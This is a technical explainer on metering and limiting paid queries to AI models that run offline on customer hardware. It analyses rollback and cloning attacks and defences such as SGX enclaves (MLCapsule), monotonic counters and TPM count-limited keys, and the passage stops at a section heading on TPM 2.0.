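# Enforcing paid usage limits on AI models that run offline on customers' devices

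## Why a query limit is hard to enforce on a device the seller does not control

Developers who sell access to an AI model usually run it on their own servers and charge by use. The customer sends a query over the internet, such as a photograph to label or a question to answer. The server returns an answer, and the billing system adds one to the customer's count. Offline metering is the attempt to count and limit use when the model runs on the customer's own phone or computer and the device does not contact the developer for each query. Developers usually sell this offline use as a prepaid quota of queries, after which the model should stop answering.

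*TinyMLOps* (Leroux et al., 2022), a survey of operating machine learning on small devices, uses Google's image-recognition service as its example of pay-per-query pricing. The service charged $1.50 per 1,000 requests, and billing was easy because every request passed through the same endpoint. If the model runs on the customer's device instead, the customer bears the computing cost of each query, but the developer still has to recover the cost of building and training the model. Leroux and colleagues therefore suggest selling prepaid packages of model calls, with the application counting calls and denying access when they run out. They write that doing this securely, offline and on untrusted hardware is "not trivial", and cite a design for offline digital payments, which face a similar difficulty. The owner of an untrusted device may change its software, copy its storage or open it up to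 avoid the limit.

The uses they had in mind were fairly modest, such as autocomplete, face recognition and spotting faults in a machine. Ordinary devices now run much more capable models. In June 2026 Apple announced an on-device model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training). The device keeps the whole model in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. A month later PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) described a 27-billion-parameter model, normally about 54 GB, that the company had compressed to 3.9 GB to fit an iPhone 17 Pro. A 5.9 GB version runs on an everyday laptop. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a desktop computer with a single gaming graphics card could already run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag may be longer in real use than on benchmarks.

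An independent developer can use less of a phone's memory than Apple can. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026) reports that an app on a phone with 8 GB of memory can reliably use only about 2 GB, and that customers will not download very large models. For now, laptops therefore seem better suited than phones to models sold by the query. On either device, the model on the customer's disk is worth much more than it would have been in 2022.

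### A thousand queries and a signed balance

Suppose a customer buys 1,000 queries on Monday. The application stores the balance in a file on the customer's disk, together with a digital signature. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, and it stops matching if anyone changes the file. After each query, the application writes and signs a new file with the balance reduced by one.

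This stops the crudest fraud. A customer who opens the file in an editor and turns 3 into 3,000 gains nothing, because the signature no longer matches and the application refuses to run. (The signing key has to sit on the customer's device too, since the application signs without calling the developer. A customer who digs the key out can sign any balance at all. Assume for the moment that the application hides it well.)

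Suppose the customer uses 100 queries on Monday and copies the file that evening, when the balance is 900. They use the remaining 900 queries on Tuesday and restore Monday's copy on Wednesday. The application accepts the balance of 900 because the file has a valid signature, which the application made on Monday. Restoring an old but validly signed or encrypted copy of stored data is called a rollback attack. The customer can repeat it for as long as the application runs.

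A customer can get around a usage limit by restoring an older copy of the data that records usage. Maheshwari, Vingralek and Shapiro described this attack on pay-per-use music and software in *How to Build a Trusted Database System on Untrusted Storage* (2000). A consumer saves the local database, buys some goods and then restores the saved copy, which wipes out the payments. Encryption does not help, they point out, because the attacker doesn't need to understand the data. In *Enabling Fairer Digital Rights Management with Trusted Computing* (2007), Sadeghi, Wolf and colleagues observed that ordinary backup software is enough to reset a licence that permits a fixed number of uses. An attacker can also roll back the program by reinstalling an old version with a known security hole. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats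 this as a separate attack that needs its own defence.

The customer could also leave the balance alone and copy the whole installation to other machines before using any queries. Each machine then has 1,000 queries, so ten machines have 10,000. This is a cloning attack, in which several copies of the same metered program each spend the same quota. Each copy still keeps an accurate count of its own use. The developer might write the machine's serial number into the signed file, but an ordinary application gets that number from the operating system, and a customer who controls the operating system can make two machines report the same number.

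### What a meter needs

To sell the 1,000 queries safely, the developer needs a query count that the customer cannot roll back, a model that cannot run without the meter, only one working copy per purchase, and a way to add more queries.

The application has to store the query balance where the customer cannot restore an earlier value from a backup. If it lowers the balance after showing the answer, the customer can also avoid using up a query by cutting the power before the new balance is saved to disk. If it lowers the balance first, an honest customer whose laptop crashes loses a query they paid for. Most developers would presumably still lower the balance first and deal with the complaints.

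Even an accurate counter cannot limit usage if the customer can run the model without it. They might remove the instruction that checks the balance, or copy the model's weights from the device, which is called direct extraction. As Leroux and colleagues note, an attacker who has the weights can set up their own copy and avoid billing altogether. Taking the weights from a server would require a break-in, but here they are already on the attacker's disk. Encrypting the model file makes extraction harder, but the application has to decrypt the model to run it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI in mobile apps, describes some tools that search an app's files for unprotected models and others that wait until the app has decrypted its model, then copy it from memory.

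Limiting a purchase to one working copy is hard because customers replace their laptops, so the meter must let them move the copy without duplicating it. Sadeghi and colleagues designed a procedure for doing this with music licences. The old device first checks that the new one runs acceptable software. It then disables its own copy of the licence, records which device will receive it, and only then sends it. The new device accepts a given licence only once. If the connection drops during the transfer, the customer could be left with no working copy, so the old device may send the licence again, but only to the recorded recipient.

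Topping up brings the replay problem back in another form. Suppose the balance runs out and the customer buys 500 more queries, which the developer adds by issuing a signed message. Unless the application records the messages it has accepted, the customer can use the same one twice. If it does, the customer can try to erase the record by restoring the disk to its state before the message was first used. The list of used top-ups therefore needs the same protection as the query count. The device may be online during a top-up, in which case the developer can check the state of the meter before selling more queries.

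Some sellers sell time instead of counting queries, such as 30 days of unlimited use. They need a clock that the customer cannot set. The licensing company Revenera gives the example of a trial with 47 days left, which appears to have about 107 if the user sets the computer's clock back two months. Revenera's software can compare the clock with timestamps it stored earlier and refuse to run if time seems to have gone backwards. But a customer who can restore old files can also restore the earlier timestamps.

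Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies*, written for its PlayReady system for protecting films and music, describes how a user can combine a restored backup with a changed clock. The user has two licences, one expiring at the end of August and the other at the end of September. They copy the licence store, later set the clock to 1 August and restore the copy, and both licences work again. Microsoft's partial remedy is to give each licence a start date too, so that no single clock setting falls within both periods. The user can still play one film at a time by setting the clock to a date within its licence period. Stronger protection comes from a secure clock, Microsoft's term for a tamper-resistant hardware clock that gets its time from an online service.

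### What special hardware adds

Software alone cannot limit its own use because anyone can copy a program and run the copy from its starting state. Cryptographers have made this point precise in their work on one-time programs. Designs that try to enforce a strict count therefore rely on hardware, and four hardware features recur in them.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and keeps data out of reach of the device's operating system. An isolated program running inside it is called an enclave. The best-studied example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which Intel has since dropped from its newer desktop chips. With SGX, the processor reserves a region of memory for enclaves and aborts any attempt by other software to read or change it (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026, *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*). If the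 developer puts the meter, the signing key and the decrypted model inside an enclave, a customer with full control of the operating system can start and stop the enclave but cannot simply read out the weights or remove the balance check. Running the model in an enclave slows it down, and many cheap devices lack this protection.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code running in an enclave. In SGX, the signature covers the identity of the program's developer and a hash of the program, a short value that changes if anyone alters the code. In the running example, the customer would download the model in encrypted form and go online once, at purchase. The developer would check that the hash matches the genuine metering program, then send the decryption key and the balance of 1,000. A program altered so that it never lowers the balance would have a different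 hash, so the developer would not send it the key or the balance.

Sealing encrypts data so that only the same enclave on the same device can read it back. An enclave loses its working memory when the power goes off, so it has to store its balance on the ordinary disk. SGX derives the sealing key from both the processor and the program, so a customer who copies the sealed balance to a second laptop cannot open it there. Sealing therefore prevents the ten-machine fraud, but it does not prevent rollback, because Monday's sealed file still opens on the machine that made it.

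A monotonic counter is a hardware counter that can only go up. Suppose it stands at 100 when the customer has 900 queries left. The enclave seals both numbers in a file. For the next query, it raises the counter to 101 and seals a new file containing 899 and 101. If the customer restores the older file, the enclave finds 100 in the file but 101 in the hardware, and stops. Maheshwari and colleagues offered essentially this remedy in their database. According to *CRISP* (2024), a paper on secure storage, such counters exist in some Intel processors, in the separate security chips found in many PCs and in a common type of flash storage, although several are slow or wear out quickly.

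Counters also cause trouble for honest customers. If the power fails after the hardware counter has moved to 101 but before the new file reaches the disk, the newest file still contains 100. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that the enclave cannot tell this crash from an attack. The developer can either lock the customer out or accept a file that is one behind the counter, which a patient customer can exploit to get free queries. A counter is also tied to one machine. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) shows that moving an enclave's data to a new computer without its counter value makes the rollback attack possible again, because the fresh counter on the new machine can match an old file.

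All four features together still do not prevent cloning on a single machine. SGX does not limit how many enclaves a user can start from the same program, and it offers no way to tell them apart because they pass the same attestation and share the same sealing key. A customer can therefore start two enclaves that both load the balance of 1,000 and find the counter at the expected value. If the program checks the counter only at startup, each enclave can then answer 1,000 queries.

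Checking the counter at every query closes this hole only if the programmer is careful. Briongos and colleagues demonstrate this on BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, using a version with a counter that other researchers had proposed. The attacker pauses the first enclave just after it raises the counter and waits for the second enclave to raise it too. Both then read the same value, and both seal data that the program will later accept as current. A query meter built in the same way would end up with two valid balances. Of the 72 SGX applications they analysed, 14 were vulnerable to cloning, including three that already used a monotonic counter against rollback. One application, Proof of Luck, avoided the problem by taking every counter on the machine at startup so that a clone would find none left, but this also leaves none for other programs that need one.

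### Three attackers

How much this matters depends on who the customer is and what they are willing to do to avoid paying. At Google's old price, a package of 1,000 queries costs $1.50, and a customer is unlikely to take a laptop apart to save that amount.

The most common attacker is surely the customer who controls the software. This person has administrator rights on their own machine and can restore files, change the clock, run several copies of a program or watch its memory with a debugger. These attacks cost almost nothing once somebody has posted a tool online. Huang and colleagues remark that attacks that observe a running model are hard to mount against another person's phone but practical on the attacker's own. With metering, the attacker always has their own device to work on. Enclaves and counters are mainly meant to stop this kind of attacker.

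A customer is harder to stop if they open the device and probe the chips, tap the wires between processor and memory, or replace the storage. Sadeghi and colleagues concede that the security chips in PCs give only limited protection against physical attack, because better protection costs more than manufacturers want to spend. The US patent *Method and apparatus for preventing piracy of digital content* states that smartcards for prepaid telephones, pay television and public transport "are broken regularly". Most satellite broadcasters dealt with this by putting the secrets on a replaceable card, so that they could restore security without replacing every receiver. A developer who relies on circuits inside the customer's processor cannot send out a new processor. If an attacker defeats the counter on one device, the developer loses that customer's fees, but an attacker who extracts the weights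 can give them to everyone else.

The last attacker only sends queries, without tampering with the software or hardware. In this attack, called query-based copying, they record each question with the model's answer and use the pairs to train a substitute. The substitute will have different weights but may do the same job, for a fraction of the original training cost. Leroux and colleagues argue that running the model on the customer's device makes this easier, because a server operator might notice thousands of suspicious requests, while a developer whose model runs offline would probably notice nothing. The meter records no violation, because the customer has paid for every query. It does limit the training data, since 1,000 queries yield only 1,000 pairs, but a customer who can also restore an earlier copy of the usage file can collect as many pairs as they have time for.

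## MLCapsule: a query budget inside an Intel enclave

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) was the first full published design for selling an AI model by the query on a computer that stays offline. It is meant for customers whose data is too sensitive to send to a server, in some cases because the law forbids it. These customers want to run the model on their own machines, while the provider wants to keep the weights secret and still charge for each query. MLCapsule puts the model and its query counter inside an SGX enclave on the customer's PC. According to the paper, this gives the provider "the same level of control and security" as a server would.

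Two programs run on the customer's machine. The provider writes the enclave program, which holds the secrets. An ordinary program outside the enclave, the service app, starts the enclave and passes data in and out. The provider can supply this app too, but the customer may write their own or get one from somebody they trust. The customer can also read the enclave's code before running it, to check that it never sends their data to the provider. This does the provider little harm, because the design treats the network's structure as public and protects only the weights.

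### Buying and spending 1,000 queries

The customer downloads both programs and starts the enclave, which generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key inside. The processor signs an attestation that covers the enclave's code and its public key. The provider checks the attestation and can also check that the customer has paid. It then encrypts the weights with the public key, sends them, and sets the enclave's threshold at 1,000 queries. The customer cannot read the weights in transit because only the enclave has the private key. The enclave decrypts the weights, seals them and passes the sealed data to the service app, which stores it on the disk. After that, the customer's machine no longer needs to contact the provider.

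To classify a photograph, the service app restores the enclave and loads the sealed data. The enclave compares its counter with the threshold and returns an error if the customer has used up the budget. Otherwise it runs the network one layer at a time, because the whole network may not fit in its memory. For each layer, the service app supplies the sealed weights, and the enclave unseals them and computes the result. After the last layer, the enclave returns the answer, and the service app stores the model and the increased counter.

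Hanzlik and colleagues admit that this is a coarse way to charge, because the customer cannot buy a few more queries at any time. They point out that Google also sold queries in batches of 1,000. A customer who wants a second batch would presumably have to repeat the setup.

An obvious way to cheat is to use up the 1,000 queries and then create a new enclave, whose counter would start at zero. In the 2021 workshop version of *MLCapsule*, Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues answer that the new enclave would have no model to run, because the provider supplies the weights only once per customer.

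This defence depends on the provider's customer records as well as on the hardware. Intel's attestation scheme at the time used anonymous group signatures, which prove that a genuine Intel chip is running the code without revealing which chip it is. The provider therefore checks its account records to see whether it has served the customer before. Applied strictly, the rule penalizes a customer whose disk fails after ten queries, because the provider cannot tell this customer from one who has used all 1,000 and wants another 1,000 for free.

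### How much slower the model runs

Hanzlik and colleagues tested MLCapsule on a desktop PC with an Intel i7-6700 processor. Enclave code cannot use operating-system features such as multi-threading and the disk, so they could not simply move a standard framework such as TensorFlow into the enclave. Instead, they used a small C++ library to wrap each type of network layer in code that unseals its weights. Their timing for each layer is an average over 100 runs and covers allocating memory, copying the sealed weights into the enclave, unsealing them, doing the computation and freeing the memory.

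| Test | Ordinary program | Inside the enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution layer, 512 × 28 × 28 | 51 ms | 61 ms | 1.2 times |
| Convolution layer, 512 × 14 × 14 | 13 ms | 30 ms | 2.3 times |
| Dense layer, 2,048 × 2,048 | 1.1 ms | 26.9 ms | 24.7 times |
| Dense layer, 4,096 × 4,096 | 4.6 ms | 96.8 ms | 20.8 times |
| VGG-16, whole network | 736 ms | 1,145 ms | 1.6 times |
| MobileNet, whole network | 197 ms | 427 ms | 2.2 times |

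Convolution layers, which scan an image for local patterns, took about 1.2 times as long on average and at most 2.3 times as long. Dense layers, which connect every input to every output, took up to about 25 times as long. Dense layers probably slow down more because they use each weight only once per query, so decrypting the weights takes up a larger share of the running time. A convolution layer applies the same few weights at many positions in the image, so the enclave decrypts each weight once and uses it many times.

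The figure of 25 also depends on how the researchers compiled the code. With the compiler's optimisation switched off, dense layers ran only about 3 times slower in the enclave. In the 2,048 × 2,048 test, optimisation cut the ordinary program's time from 10.2 ms to 1.1 ms, but the enclave's only from 37.1 ms to 26.9 ms. Hanzlik and colleagues suspect that the compiler is better at optimising code without calls to the SGX library. A real product would use optimised code, so 25 is the fairer figure.

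Memory was the other constraint. SGX on this machine reserved 128 MB for enclaves, of which an application could use about 90 MB. The weights of the 4,096 × 4,096 layer take up 64 MB, and the enclave needed another 64 MB for the sealed copy while unsealing it. This exceeded the limit, and the layer took one second to run. The researchers fixed this by encrypting the weights in 2 MB chunks, so the enclave could copy in and decrypt one at a time. The layer then needed only about 4 MB more than an ordinary one, and the time fell to 0.097 seconds. They used chunks only for layers with more than 48 MB of data, such as the first two dense layers of VGG-16.

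VGG-16 and MobileNet are both image-recognition networks, and a customer would notice the time taken by the whole network. Waiting 1.1 seconds instead of 0.7 seems tolerable for labelling a photograph. The MobileNet result is a little odd, though. MobileNet consists largely of a lighter kind of convolution (depthwise separable), and most layers of this kind ran about as fast in the enclave as outside it when the researchers timed them separately, yet the whole network took more than twice as long. Hanzlik and colleagues suggest using the layer timings to estimate the slowdown for other networks, but the MobileNet result suggests that these estimates could be quite inaccurate.

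The dense layers are probably the better guide to a modern language model, which typically uses most of its weights once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. In the largest dense test, the enclave added about 92 ms for 64 MB of weights. At that rate, a 5.9 GB model, the size of the laptop version of Bonsai 27B, would need more than eight extra seconds per token, making it too slow to be practical on the hardware MLCapsule used. A newer processor would decrypt faster, and an enclave with enough memory could decrypt the weights once and keep them.

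### Where the budget breaks

The claim of server-like control rests partly on a mathematical proof. The proof compares the real system with a simulation in which the encrypted package contains a zero instead of the weights, and the answers come straight from the provider's model. As long as nobody can forge an attestation or break the encryption, an attacker cannot tell the two apart. Anything they could learn from MLCapsule, they could therefore learn by sending queries to a server.

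This is a useful result about the secrecy of the weights, though it excludes attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It does not cover payment, because the attacker in the proof has no query budget and the enclave program has commands for training, setup and classification but no query counter. The proof also assumes idealised hardware that keeps the enclave's state out of the customer's reach, whereas a real SGX enclave has to store its state on the customer's disk.

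This leaves the budget open to a rollback attack. Just after setup, the sealed files on the disk contain the weights, a threshold of 1,000 queries and a counter at 0. The customer can copy these files to a USB stick, use all 1,000 queries, put the copied files back and restart the enclave. The enclave then loads the old files, which reset the counter to 0.

The workshop version's argument about new enclaves does not help here. The once-per-customer rule stops a customer from getting a second set of weights from the provider, but this customer never asks for one. A new enclave on the same machine can open the set already on their disk.

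The customer may be able to reset the budget without the USB stick. In the workshop version's diagram, the enclave returns the classification in step 4, and the service app stores the model and counter in step 5. A customer who writes their own service app, as the design allows, can leave out step 5. The files on the disk then stay as they were after setup, and restarting the enclave restores the full budget.

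The provider could lose about $300 a day at Google's old price, because a PC running MobileNet around the clock at 427 ms per image could classify about 200,000 images a day. The customer still cannot read the weights or move the sealed files to a faster machine, so the loss is limited to what one PC can compute. But they can run a small classification business on that PC, or collect as many answers as they like to train a substitute model.

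Both versions of *MLCapsule* acknowledge that SGX cannot guarantee that sealed data is current. They mention two existing remedies, hardware counters and "distributed software-based strategies". *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) describes the distributed kind as relying on a group of enclaves on different machines to detect old data. This suits a data centre, but a laptop that has to consult other machines before each query is no longer offline, so the hardware counter is the remaining option.

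To use a hardware counter, MLCapsule's enclave would have to raise the counter and seal the new balance before it released each answer, instead of afterwards. The customer would then gain nothing by restoring the files from the USB stick or skipping the storage step. Hanzlik and colleagues did not measure how much time a hardware counter would add to each query.

The enclave would also have to guard against clones, which a counter alone does not stop. Briongos and Soriente point out that the attack works only if the two copies run at the same time. If the second enclave starts after the first has saved its new state, the counter forces it to load that state.

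Briongos and Soriente propose a detector for this, CloneBuster, which needs no outside help. Enclaves with the same code all use the same small part of the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory. Each enclave fills that part with its own data and repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read back. If a clone is running, the two push each other's data out of the cache, and the reads slow down. In their tests, CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4% and scored up to 0.999 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It must be paired with a counter, since it cannot detect an old file. A seller would also have to decide how to handle occasional false alarms, which would lock out paying customers.

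MLCapsule is so exposed because it keeps a prepaid balance. Briongos and colleagues surveyed 72 SGX applications, including seven machine-learning systems, and found none of the seven vulnerable to cloning. Rollback attacks did not apply to five of them, and the other two used monotonic counters to prevent such attacks. Old files pose little risk to an enclave that only keeps a model secret, because the weights don't change. If the enclave also keeps a balance, an old file is worth money because it can show a higher balance than the customer has left.

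The operator of a server can also suspend an account that sends suspicious queries. Hanzlik and colleagues argue that MLCapsule ties each enclave to a known person, so the provider can identify and expel customers who attack the model. MLCapsule includes detectors for model stealing, so the enclave can refuse suspicious queries. But the enclave stops communicating with the provider after setup, so the provider would learn of an attack only if the customer's machine came online and reported it. One of the detectors also needs a log of past queries, which the customer can roll back just as they can roll back the counter.

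The claim of equal control holds up reasonably well for the weights, provided that SGX is secure. It fails for the query budget, at least until somebody adds a counter and a defence against clones. But both versions warn against using the SGX chips of the time in practice, because other researchers had found a devastating attack on them.

### Intel drops SGX from consumer PCs

MLCapsule also needs customers to have an Intel processor that supports SGX. Intel introduced SGX with its Skylake generation, which includes the i7-6700, and Hanzlik and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that every PC with an Intel processor would eventually have it. The workshop version repeated this assumption in 2021, when Intel had already begun to phase SGX out of its Core processors. Intel says it deprecated SGX from the 11th generation of these processors onwards, and its datasheet for the 12th generation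 lists SGX among the technologies no longer supported (Intel, 2025).

At least one consumer product depended on SGX much as MLCapsule would have. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs carry copy-protected films, and playing them on a Windows PC required SGX. In *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies*, CyberLink tells users of its PowerDVD player that supporting these discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows is "no longer feasible". It advises those who want to keep watching the discs to stay with 7th- to 10th-generation Intel chips, and to check that any update to Windows or Intel's drivers still supports SGX before installing it. Customers who had already bought the discs, the drive and the software could not use them together on a new computer. A developer who sold prepaid queries through SGX would have had to give customers similar advice or refund them.

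MLCapsule needs a working attestation service for every new sale. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the service based on Enhanced Privacy ID, the anonymous signature scheme that MLCapsule describes. Intel had stated that all its consumer processors with SGX supported this scheme. The replacement requires Flexible Launch Control, a hardware feature that Intel describes as present in several lines of its Xeon server and workstation processors. An older PC like the one in the MLCapsule tests therefore appears to be unable to use Intel's attestation any longer, although Intel does not say this outright. An enclave already set up on such a PC could keep running, because it needs no outside contact after setup, but the provider could not sell to new customers with such PCs.

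In release notes from March, Intel (2026) also says it expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX software by the end of 2026, while the Linux versions continue.

Intel still offers SGX on Xeon processors, and the newest chips on its list support up to 512 GB of enclave memory each, compared with the 90 MB available to MLCapsule. A hospital with its own server could keep a large model decrypted inside an enclave instead of unsealing it for every query. The balance would still need protection from rollback, and Briongos and colleagues report that SGX has no hardware monotonic counters available on cloud servers. The provider would have to use a counter elsewhere in the machine, such as in a separate security chip.

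## Count-limited keys: a 2006 design for the TPM security chip

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small, cheap security chip found in many PCs. An industry body, the Trusted Computing Group, writes its specification. The chip only carries out a fixed set of commands sent by the main processor, so it cannot run an AI model or a seller's own program. But it holds secret keys that never leave it and has counters that only go up.

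TPM 1.2, the specification in force in 2006, required only four counters per chip. Once software had raised one of them, it could not raise the others until the computer restarted. A customer with prepaid balances from five sellers would need five counters, all usable without a restart. The Trusted Computing Group expected a trusted operating system to solve this by using the one working counter to maintain many "virtual" ones. Microsoft had outlined such a system, but it needed special features in the processor, memory controller and startup software, and customers would have had to switch operating systems.

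*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) aims to do the same job with the chip alone. It assumes the customer may control everything else in the machine, including the operating system and the main processor. The virtual monotonic counters are stored on the ordinary disk, and the chip makes it possible to detect any attempt to set one back. The customer can still destroy a counter, but would lose only their own balance.

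### Many counters from one log

The first of their two schemes worked on existing chips. It used the chip's one working counter as a clock. To increment any virtual counter, the software advanced the clock by one and assigned the new reading to that counter.

Suppose the clock stands at 57 and the customer has balances with sellers A and B. A purchase from A moves the clock to 58 and sets A's counter to 58. Two purchases from B then move the clock to 60, so the next purchase from A sets A's counter to 61. A could not have predicted this jump, because it depends on how often the customer used B. But A's counter can never fall, because the clock never does. van Dijk, Rhodes and colleagues, in *Offline Untrusted Storage with Immediate Detection of Forking and Replay Attacks* (2007), explain that the jumps do no harm because a program can spot an old file just by knowing whether the counter has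 changed since somebody signed the file.

The chip signs a certificate for every increment, and the customer's machine keeps the certificates on its disk. Before the last purchase, when the clock read 60, the machine could prove that A's counter stood at 58 by presenting the certificates for 58, 59 and 60 and a freshly signed clock reading. A's program would check that no number was missing and that 59 and 60 did not belong to A. If the customer later hides the certificate for 61, the gap gives them away. (A's program has to run somewhere the customer cannot alter it, such as a shop's payment terminal or an enclave.)

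The log can become so long that checking it is slow. If the customer uses B ten thousand times between two purchases from A, A's program has to check ten thousand certificates. Van Dijk and colleagues shorten the work by having the program sign a confirmation after each full check, so that the next check can start from there. Power cuts are harder to handle. If the power fails after the clock has moved but before the machine has saved the certificate, the log has a permanent gap, and sellers' programs can no longer verify any counter last raised before it. One crash could therefore put the customer's balance with every seller in doubt.

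The log also cannot limit how often somebody uses a key. The chip does not store the virtual counters' values, so it cannot block a key that has reached its limit.

### A tree of eight counters

The second scheme needed a new chip command, but its counters go up by exactly one each time. It uses a hash tree (or Merkle tree), which condenses any number of counters into one short value.

With eight counters, for example, the machine computes a hash of each one, H1 to H8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that H1 and H2 give H12, and H5 and H6 give H56. It hashes the results in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, and hashes those two to get the root. Changing any counter changes the root. The chip stores only the 20-byte root. The counters and all the other hashes stay on the customer's disk, where the customer can alter them.

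Suppose the software needs to raise counter 6 from 3 to 4. It sends the chip the counter's current record and the hashes H5, H78 and H1234 from the disk. The chip then computes the hashes up the tree twice, once with the old value and once with the new one.

| Step | With the old value, 3 | With the new value, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash counter 6 | H6 | H6′ |
| Combine with H5 | H56 = hash(H5, H6) | H56′ = hash(H5, H6′) |
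| Combine with H78 | H5678 = hash(H56, H78) | H5678′ = hash(H56′, H78) |
| Combine with H1234 | root = hash(H1234, H5678) | root′ = hash(H1234, H5678′) |

The chip compares the root in the middle column with the one in its memory. If they match, the software has supplied the true current value, and the chip replaces the stored root with root′. If they differ, it stops and changes nothing.

Suppose the customer saved the whole disk when counter 6 was at 3 and restores it after the increase. The old files are consistent with each other, but they produce the old root, and the chip now holds root′. To match it, the customer would have to find a different set of values that hashes to root′, which is computationally infeasible with a good hash function.

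With eight counters, the software supplies three hashes, one for each level of the tree. Sixteen counters need four, because doubling the number of counters adds only one level. In general, N counters need log₂ N hashes. A tree of 32 levels can hold about 4.3 billion counters, and the software would send 32 hashes of 20 bytes each, or 640 bytes, which is less than the 4,096 bytes that TPMs of the time could accept at once.

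The tree also makes it easier to recover from a crash. If the power fails while the chip is incrementing a counter from 3 to 4, the software may have no record of whether the chip finished. It can have the chip check the value 4, and if the chip rejects it, the counter is still at 3. This works only if the chip always ends up with either the complete old root or the complete new one. TPM 1.2 did not guarantee this, and Sarmenta and colleagues thought it would require extra hardware inside the chip. A customer whose disk fails without a backup still loses all eight counters, because the chip cannot rebuild them from one hash.

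### Keys with a fixed number of uses

Because the chip itself now checks each counter's value, it can block a key's use when the counter is too high. Sarmenta and colleagues used this check to create "count-limited objects", or "clobs", which are encrypted keys or data that the chip will use only while a particular virtual counter is within a set range.

TPM 1.2 already let a seller encrypt a key so that only one customer's chip could use it, but the customer could then use it as often as they liked. The new design attaches to the key a condition that names a counter and a range, such as 1 to 10. The customer's software can read the condition but cannot change it, because a hash of the condition is inside the encrypted part. To use the key, the software puts its request inside the command that raises the counter. The chip raises the counter, checks that the new value is in range, and only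 then signs or decrypts. No other command can run between these steps.

The simplest version is an n-time-use key, which stops working after n uses. The seller first checks that the customer has a genuine TPM, then has the chip create a new counter and ties the key to it. Each use raises the counter by one. The customer can't reset the count by deleting the counter and creating another in the same place, because each new counter's identity includes a fresh random number and the key remains tied to the old counter.

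In an n-out-of-m set, several encrypted items share one counter. A film distributor could put 50 encrypted films on a customer's disk and let the customer open any three. Every film has the range 1 to 3. Opening the first film raises the shared counter to 1, and after the third film is opened, the other 47 stay locked. A model developer could sell specialised versions of a model in the same way.

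An n-copy transferable object can move between machines without creating extra uses. Suppose a customer has used a 1,000-use key 100 times and wants to move 400 uses to a second laptop. The first laptop's chip raises its counter from 100 to 500, then creates a key with a limit of 400 for the second laptop's chip. The first laptop now has 500 uses left and the second has 400, for a total of 900, the same as before the transfer. The condition can also limit the number of machines without limiting the number of uses. A family could then pass a film around indefinitely, with at most three computers able to play it at any one time.

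Before sending the key, the first chip must check that the recipient is another genuine TPM and not a program imitating one. TPM 1.2 left this check to the machine's owner or a trusted program, which is inadequate when the owner is the person who might cheat. Sarmenta and colleagues suggest putting a certificate authority's public key inside the object so that the chip can check the recipient's certificates itself.

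### Selling queries in batches

A developer could use an n-time decryption key to sell model queries, though Sarmenta and colleagues had films and digital cash in mind. Suppose the developer sells 1,000 queries as ten batches of 100. The customer downloads the encrypted model and a ten-use key that unlocks it. To start a batch, the metering program sends the chip a request to unlock the model, which consumes one of the key's ten uses. The program answers 100 queries, erases the unlocked model from memory and sends the chip another request.

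This stops the USB-stick attack on MLCapsule, because the number of batches left no longer depends on a file that the customer can restore. Cloning the program doesn't help the customer either, because each copy must unlock the model separately and the chip counts both unlocks. The developer has to choose the batch size carefully, because if the laptop crashes after ten queries, the customer loses the other 90 in that batch.

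This design works only if the model runs in a protected environment. The chip can decrypt a key but cannot run a neural network, so the unlocked model has to go into the computer's ordinary memory. On an unprotected PC, the customer could copy the weights from there during the first batch and then run the model without the chip.

The metering program therefore belongs in an enclave, and the chip has to send the secret to the enclave without the operating system reading it. An arrangement based on the paper's digital-cash scheme would be neater. In that scheme, a shop sends the customer's chip a random number, and the chip signs it with an n-time signing key. Each signature is worth a fixed sum. An enclave could charge for queries in the same way. It would keep the sealed model on the disk and require a signature on a new random number before each batch of queries. The operating system could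 read the signature but would gain nothing, because another enclave would require a signature on a different number.

TPM 1.2 offered an alternative to an enclave. A seller could tie a key to a record of the software that the computer had loaded, which let the developer release the model only to an approved operating system. But this requires a trusted operating system, which Sarmenta and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their design works without one when the chip does the whole job, such as signing a payment, but a model still needs protection outside the chip.

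### How fast the chip could count

Sarmenta and colleagues timed a Broadcom TPM 1.2 chip in an HP DC7600 desktop. The chip took about 12 milliseconds to compute a hash and 0.9 seconds to produce a signature. Raising the counter and signing a record of the increase took 1.4 seconds and could be done only once every 2.1 seconds. TPM 1.2 let manufacturers impose a wait of up to five seconds so that frequent updates would not wear out the counter's memory.

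They built the log-based scheme and confirmed that it could raise a counter about once every 2.1 seconds. They could only estimate the speed of the hash tree, because no chip had the new command. For a tree of 32 levels, they estimated about 1.7 seconds, made up of 0.9 seconds for the signature, 32 hashes at 12 milliseconds each and 0.4 seconds to store the new root. They estimated 3.2 seconds for a tree of 160 levels, which is enough to give every key its own counter without anyone having to assign numbers.

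These figures count one hash per level, but an increment needs two, one for the old value and one for the new. Counting both would raise the 32-level estimate to about 2.1 seconds. The error probably matters little, because much of the 12 milliseconds was likely spent sending the chip a separate command for each hash, and the new command would receive all its inputs at once.

At these speeds, counting every query would be practical only for slow models. MLCapsule's enclave classified an image with MobileNet in 0.43 seconds, so a chip that could count only once every 2.1 seconds would make the customer wait about five times as long per image. Counting in batches of 100 would add about 0.02 seconds per image. For a language model that takes half a minute to write an answer, the developer could probably count each query and avoid disputes over lost batches.

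### What TPM 2.0 allows

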